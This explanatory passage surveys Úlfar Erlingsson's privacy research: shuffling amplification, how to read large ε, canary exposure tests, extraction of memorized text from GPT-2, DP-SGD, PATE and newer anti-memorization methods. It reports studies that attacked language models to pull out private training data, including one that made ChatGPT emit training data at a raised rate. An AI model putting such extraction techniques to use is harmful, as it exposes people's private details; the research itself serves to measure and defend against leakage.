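Prochlo's designers had not worked out how much privacy a user gains from anonymity alone. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved that the gain can be very large. Suppose n users each send one report with a local privacy loss of ε₀, and a shuffler puts the reports in random order. If n is at least 1,000, ε₀ is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/100, the central privacy loss is at most

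ε = 12 · ε₀ · √(ln(1/δ)/n)

With a million users, ε₀ = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 12 × 0.4 × √(18.4/1,000,000), or about 0.021. This guarantee is about 19 times as strong as the local one, without any additional noise. At this δ, the formula improves on the local guarantee only with more than about 2,650 reports.

The proof depends on the attacker not knowing which report belongs to the target. Even after seeing some of the reports, the attacker can assign a probability of at most e^(2ε₀)/n to the next one being the target's. Each report therefore reveals an amount proportional to 1/n. The privacy losses from the n reports partly cancel, so the total is proportional to √n times the loss from one report, instead of n times, which gives the 1/√n in the formula. Cheu and colleagues independently proved a similar result for one-bit answers at about the same time.

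The bound becomes much weaker when the local noise is light, because it grows roughly as e^(3ε₀). At ε₀ = 4.39, the value from the RAPPOR example, the paper's general formula offers no improvement until there are more than two trillion reports. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) identified this as a key limitation and gave a new, nearly optimal analysis.

The theorem also assumes that the shuffler keeps its random order secret and that nothing else in a report identifies the sender. Everyone in the group must add noise in the same way, or the type of noise could help identify them. The group of users must stay fixed, and the proof doesn't account for what someone might learn from when a report arrives. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledged that real systems break these last two assumptions, since users come and go and a private event on a device may trigger a report. If the shuffler secretly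 shares its records with the analyst, users keep their local guarantee of ε₀ but lose the extra privacy from shuffling.

The same paper offers a local method for values that change, which RAPPOR handled badly. Suppose an operator wants to know how many users are abroad on each of d days, and each user's answer changes at most k times. Each phone picks one of its changes at random and ignores the others. It also picks a block length, such as one, two or four days, and after each block sends a randomized answer about whether the chosen change happened in it. The server combines the blocks and scales up the totals to compensate for the ignored changes. All of a phone's reports together stay within a single ε, however closely its daily values are related. The error is proportional to at most k(log d)²√n/ε, so extending the study by many days reduces accuracy only slightly.

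### How to read a large ε

Erlingsson and his co-authors concluded from the shuffling theorem that companies collecting locally private data may protect users far better than their published ε suggests, because they usually also anonymize the reports. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) made this argument more broadly, pointing out that ε is an upper bound on privacy loss, so a large value may only mean that the analysis was crude.

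Erlingsson and colleagues were responding to an experiment in which Jayaraman and Evans added noise while training machine-learning models, then tried to identify which records had been in the training data. The models were trained to the same ε under several methods of calculating it, and the attack worked better on those whose ε came from newer methods. Erlingsson and colleagues explained that the newer methods need less noise to prove the same ε, so those models were less private, which could make the methods themselves look less safe. When they compared four models that fit their training data about equally well, the attack identified 152 and 138 records from the two models with a calculated ε of 100, 157 from the model with an ε of 10, and 122 from the model with an ε of 1.

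In their own tests, they used three methods to analyze models trained with the same noise and obtained an ε of 8,421, 37,722 or 10. An attack correctly flagged 7.8% of the training records and wrongly flagged 5% of other records, from which they calculated that the true ε was at least 0.04, far below 10. Another inequality in the same paper narrows this gap by giving a higher minimum. It limits the rate of correct flags to e^ε times the rate of wrong flags, plus δ, so the true ε must be at least ln(7.8/5), or about 0.44.

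There are still strong reasons to distrust large values of ε. An ε of 10 allows one person's data to make a result about 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee. A failed attack doesn't prove that the data is safe, because someone may later find a better one, and Erlingsson and his co-authors described their own attacks as "fairly simplistic". Outsiders usually can't check whether a company makes its reports anonymous. A system with a large ε doesn't necessarily leak, but its users have to rely on the company's word or on the weakness of known attacks.

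Published values of ε, even small ones, are comparable only if they were calculated by similar methods. In the experiment by Jayaraman and Evans, the attack identified no records from a model with ε = 1 under the simplest method, but 122 from a model with ε = 1 under the newest.

### Aggregation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still refining the mathematics of shuffling, for example in *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025). Chrome's Private Aggregation, a related attempt to measure groups without exposing individuals, has ended. The tool measured activity across websites and produced reports designed to be combined into totals, according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*. In October 2025, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it would retire the tool along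 with most of its related advertising technology. It cited low adoption and feedback about the tools' expected value, and did not report any failure of their privacy protections. Chrome's schedule set their removal for July 2026.

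## What did he show about private data in machine-learning models?

A model trained on people's data can reveal private information about one of them, just as a published statistic can. Erlingsson and several groups of co-authors measured how much private text language models retain and worked on ways to train models that retain less.

A language model assigns a probability to each word or character that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to reduce the loss:

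L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th word or character of a training text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next. Grammar, spelling and common phrases are enough to predict much of a text, but they don't help with the digits of a phone number. The model can reduce its loss on those digits only by storing them in its parameters. If someone later enters the words that came before the number, the model may supply the number. Storing rare training text that the model doesn't need for its task is called unintended memorization.

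### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a way to measure unintended memorization. Nicholas Carlini was the first author and Erlingsson was one of the other four. Their test has three steps:

1. The tester makes up a secret, called a canary, by filling a fixed format with random values. An example is "The random number is" followed by nine random digits.
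2. The tester adds the canary to the training data, once or many times, and trains the model as usual.
3. The tester ranks the canary among all the secrets that could have filled the format, from the one the model finds most likely to the one it finds least likely.

Because the digits are random, a model that has not memorized them has no reason to rank them near the top. The result of the test is the canary's exposure:

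exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

|R| is the number of possible secrets. For nine digits it is 10⁹, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. An attacker who tried secrets in the model's order would then need 1,000 guesses, compared with about 500 million on average without the model. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses.

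In one experiment, the canary 281265017 ranked first among the billion possibilities. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

Ranking every possible secret is slow, so Carlini and his co-authors usually estimated exposure from a sample. They checked the estimates by trying to recover canaries from models. With about 2³⁰ possible secrets, they always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

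### When models memorize

Carlini and colleagues found that memorization starts well before overtraining, the stage at which more training makes a model worse at predicting new text. Many researchers had associated memorization with that stage. In a small model trained on financial news, a canary's exposure was 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In another run, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model was best at predicting new text.

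The model was also too small to hold a copy of its training data. It still retained the canary when the team shrank its parameters to about 0.6 MB, roughly a third the size of the compressed data.

To test the method on real secrets, they used e-mails written by employees of the energy company Enron and published by a US regulator. They trained a separate model on the messages of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. They recovered three of the ten secrets they studied: two credit card numbers and one social security number.

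Their largest test was on Smart Compose, Google's feature for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an e-mail. The feature learned from the e-mails of millions of people and shows its suggestions to others. The team added canaries of five or seven random words to the training data, between 1 and 10,000 times each. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which means that about one in 1,000 alternatives ranked at least as high as the canary. For a canary with three unknown words, that would leave around a billion candidates or more.

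Although two of the five researchers, including Erlingsson, worked for Google, this is good evidence that Smart Compose did not memorize rare phrases of the kind tested, but weaker evidence about other kinds of secrets. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that canary results depend heavily on the design of the test. The five OpenAI researchers fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a narrower task. In their simplest experiment, the task was to rewrite rough e-mails formally, and each canary e-mail contained a four-digit code.

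When the rough draft showed the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it later, even after extensive repetition. They could learn to recall it reliably if the draft hid the code but they had to produce it anyway. The models showed no memorization of codes that appeared twice when every canary appeared twice, but clear memorization of such codes when other canaries appeared up to 64 times.

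In 2018, Carlini and his co-authors reported that a canary's exact format made little difference. The two findings are compatible, because most of the earlier models learned to predict whole texts, while the 2026 models learned to predict only the answers. But a developer who finds low exposure for one set of canaries can't assume that real secrets are safe. This matters because developers of large models use such tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 as an example.

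### What came out of GPT-2

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied text that nobody had planted in the training data. Carlini was again the first author. Erlingsson, by then at Apple, was one of six co-authors who proposed the research question and defined what an attacker could do.

The team chose GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of web pages, because both the model and its sources were already public. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with the model and used several statistical measures to select 1,800 that it might have memorized. They searched for these on the web, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Together they confirmed that the model had memorized 604 of them, or about a third. The best selection method was right 67% of the time.

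The 604 examples fell into 18 overlapping categories, including these:

| Kind of text | Confirmed examples |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Names of people, outside news stories | 46 |
| Random-looking strings, such as identifiers | 35 |
| Contact details, half of them for private individuals | 32 |
| Computer code | 31 |

Much of this text was harmless, and some of it, such as software licenses, appears on thousands of websites. But GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log in only one training document. It had memorized a random string of 87 characters that occurred ten times, all on one page. Some of the reproduced text had since disappeared from the web.

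Carlini and colleagues showed that a large model's loss can be far lower on some passages of its training data, even when its average loss is only slightly lower on that data than on new text. GPT-2's average loss was about 10% lower on its training data. Researchers had expected large models to memorize little because this average difference is small.

Larger models memorized more. One web page in the training data contained links, each repeated a different number of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times. A version about a quarter of that size reproduced roughly half as many, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

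The figure of 604 is a minimum, since the team inspected only 0.3% of the text they generated. It does not measure how often ordinary users would see someone's private details, because the team chose suspicious passages to inspect.

Later models still leaked training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered gigabytes of training data from models with public parameters. They also found an attack that made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. Training ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant had hidden the memorized text but had not removed it.

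Developers can block output that matches the training data word for word, but a model can also reveal a private fact in new words. The count of 604 leaves out such leaks because it includes only exact matches. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for leaks closer to this kind by fine-tuning models on real medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier, and later giving the models the identifier without the case. The models had partly memorized which patient had which diagnosis. A filter for copied sentences could easily miss such a leak, because disease names are ordinary text and the link to the patient can be worded in any way. More reliable protection has to limit what the model learns about each person.

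### Training with noise

Carlini and colleagues tested several defenses against memorization in *The Secret Sharer*. Three standard techniques for simplifying models or preventing overtraining had no effect. The researchers recommended removing secrets from the data before training, but no filter can recognize every secret, and an automatic one they built missed some.

The defense that worked was differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Martín Abadi and six colleagues, not including Erlingsson, introduced it in 2016. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient g, a list of the changes to the parameters that would reduce the loss on that example. DP-SGD first limits the size of each gradient to a fixed number C:

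g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adds random noise in proportion to C. The noise hides the contribution of any one example but not the patterns that many examples share. The guarantee also covers paraphrases, because nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken it.

The team trained a small language model on data that contained one canary:

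| Training | Privacy loss (ε) | Loss on new text | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No limit | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| DP-SGD | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| DP-SGD | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| DP-SGD | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| DP-SGD | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The researchers could recover the canary only from the model trained without differential privacy. Even training with an ε of a billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, prevented its recovery. This supports Erlingsson's argument that a large ε doesn't necessarily mean a model will leak private data, though the test used only one canary. An ε below 1 gives a real guarantee, but here it raised the model's loss by 44%.

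The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If k training records contain the same person's data, that person's privacy loss can be k times as large. Carlini and his co-authors on the GPT-2 paper thought it unclear how to apply differential privacy to text from the web, because the same phone number may appear on several pages.

### PATE

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE, adds noise to votes instead of gradients. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the method, with Erlingsson as one of the five authors. It works as follows:

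1. The developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains one model, a "teacher", on each part.
2. The teachers vote on the correct labels for some public examples. The developer adds random noise to each vote count and keeps only the label with the highest total.
3. A new model, the "student", learns from the public examples and these labels. The developer releases the student and keeps the teachers secret.

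Suppose 250 teacher models classify a handwritten digit, and 220 vote for 3, 20 for 8 and 10 for 5. The developer draws noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20, as in the paper, and gets −14 for the digit 3, +9 for 8 and +22 for 5. The noisy totals are 206, 29 and 32, so the label is 3, assuming none of the seven digits without votes gets a noisy total above 206.

One person's record can affect only one teacher. If that teacher switched its vote from 3 to 8, the counts would be 219 and 21. By the paper's formula, the upper bound on the chance of a label other than 3 would rise from 0.060% to 0.064%. The label therefore reveals almost nothing about the record.

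A close vote reveals more than one with strong agreement. If 128 teachers chose 3 and 122 chose 8, noise would put 8 ahead about 43% of the time, and switching one vote from 3 to 8 would raise this to 45%. Papernot and his co-authors therefore calculated the privacy loss from the actual votes, which reduced ε from 5.80 to 2.04 for 100 votes on handwritten digits.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018), which Erlingsson also co-authored, improved the method by discarding examples on which the teachers disagreed. Votes on those examples weakened privacy the most and were the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improved both privacy and accuracy. The team also switched to Gaussian noise, which rarely produces extreme values. They tested the new version on 150 printed symbols, with 5,000 teachers and training data in which at least 10% of the labels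 were wrong.

PATE needs enough private data to train many teachers, as well as public examples for the student. It suits tasks with a fixed list of answers. A language model would be harder to train this way, because each word it learned to predict could require another vote and add to the privacy loss.

### Security principles from the 1970s

In *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017), Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues judged DP-SGD and PATE by Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles for protecting information in computers. The acknowledgments of *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) credit Abadi with originating the analysis.

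Both methods did well on open design, because their protection does not depend on keeping the method secret. Neither did well on simplicity. DP-SGD changes the central step of training, which the eight authors compared to "open-heart surgery", and PATE has more parts.

PATE had the advantage on another principle, that people should be able to understand how their data is protected. If 100 separately trained models all classify a picture as a cat, the answer probably doesn't depend on any one training picture. Few users could follow the equivalent argument for DP-SGD. Abadi and his co-authors wrote that this principle was one of the starting points for PATE.

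They were most critical of how the methods handle failure. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mistakes to result in refused access and systems to record any breach. The δ in differential privacy instead allows a small chance that a method reveals private data, and neither method would detect the disclosure. The authors left open how serious this is, since the weakness may be in the theory rather than the methods.

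### The cost in accuracy

The main objection to private training is that it makes models less accurate. Erlingsson and his co-authors reduced this cost for DP-SGD in Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020), *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They noticed that signals inside a network grow very large during private training. The gradients grow as well, so DP-SGD cuts away more of the useful information. The team replaced the usual function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, which has no upper limit, with a bounded one:

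φ(x) = s/(1 + e^(−Tx)) − o

The numbers s, T and o set the curve's height, steepness and offset. This change raised accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of objects from 61.6% to 66.2% at the same ε.

| Task | Method | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | PATE, 2016 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | PATE, 2018 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
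| Handwritten digits | DP-SGD with tempered sigmoids | 2.93 | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| House numbers | PATE, 2016 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | PATE, 2018 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| 150 printed symbols | PATE, 2018 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |
| Photographs of objects | DP-SGD with tempered sigmoids | 7.53 | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Protecting privacy reduced accuracy slightly on easy tasks and by about ten percentage points on harder ones. PATE's results also relied on public examples that DP-SGD did not need.

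Erlingsson argued that private training worsens language models mostly on text they need not learn. Radebaugh and Erlingsson (2019), in *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy*, announced a free Google library that lets developers use DP-SGD with small changes to their code. They compared an ordinary and a private model of financial news. The private model was about 6% worse by a standard measure of prediction, mainly because it did not learn odd sentences such as the partly Polish "the naczelnik stands too". They gave no ε for this model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a strong privacy guarantee would worsen prediction.

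Rare text can also be valuable. In the blog post *TensorFlow Differential Privacy*, Erlingsson acknowledges that hiding outliers can remove "relevant or interesting data", especially in language. According to the description of O'Reilly's *TensorFlow Privacy* talk that October, the expected effect is only "to slightly reduce utility".

That now looks optimistic for fine-tuning on sensitive text. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays and medical cases, differential privacy removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning. They also found that stopping training when the model performed best on new text prevented much of the memorization, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which are often the private ones. With this early stopping, larger models did not consistently memorize more. This differs from the GPT-2 result, but that study concerned a model's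 original training on web pages.

Their alternative, TRAP, trains a second model on the other half of the data and penalizes the main model wherever it predicts a word much more confidently than the second model does. This brought memorization close to that of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. But TRAP has no differential-privacy guarantee, and its evidence comes from four measures of memorization, so a new kind of attack might still succeed.
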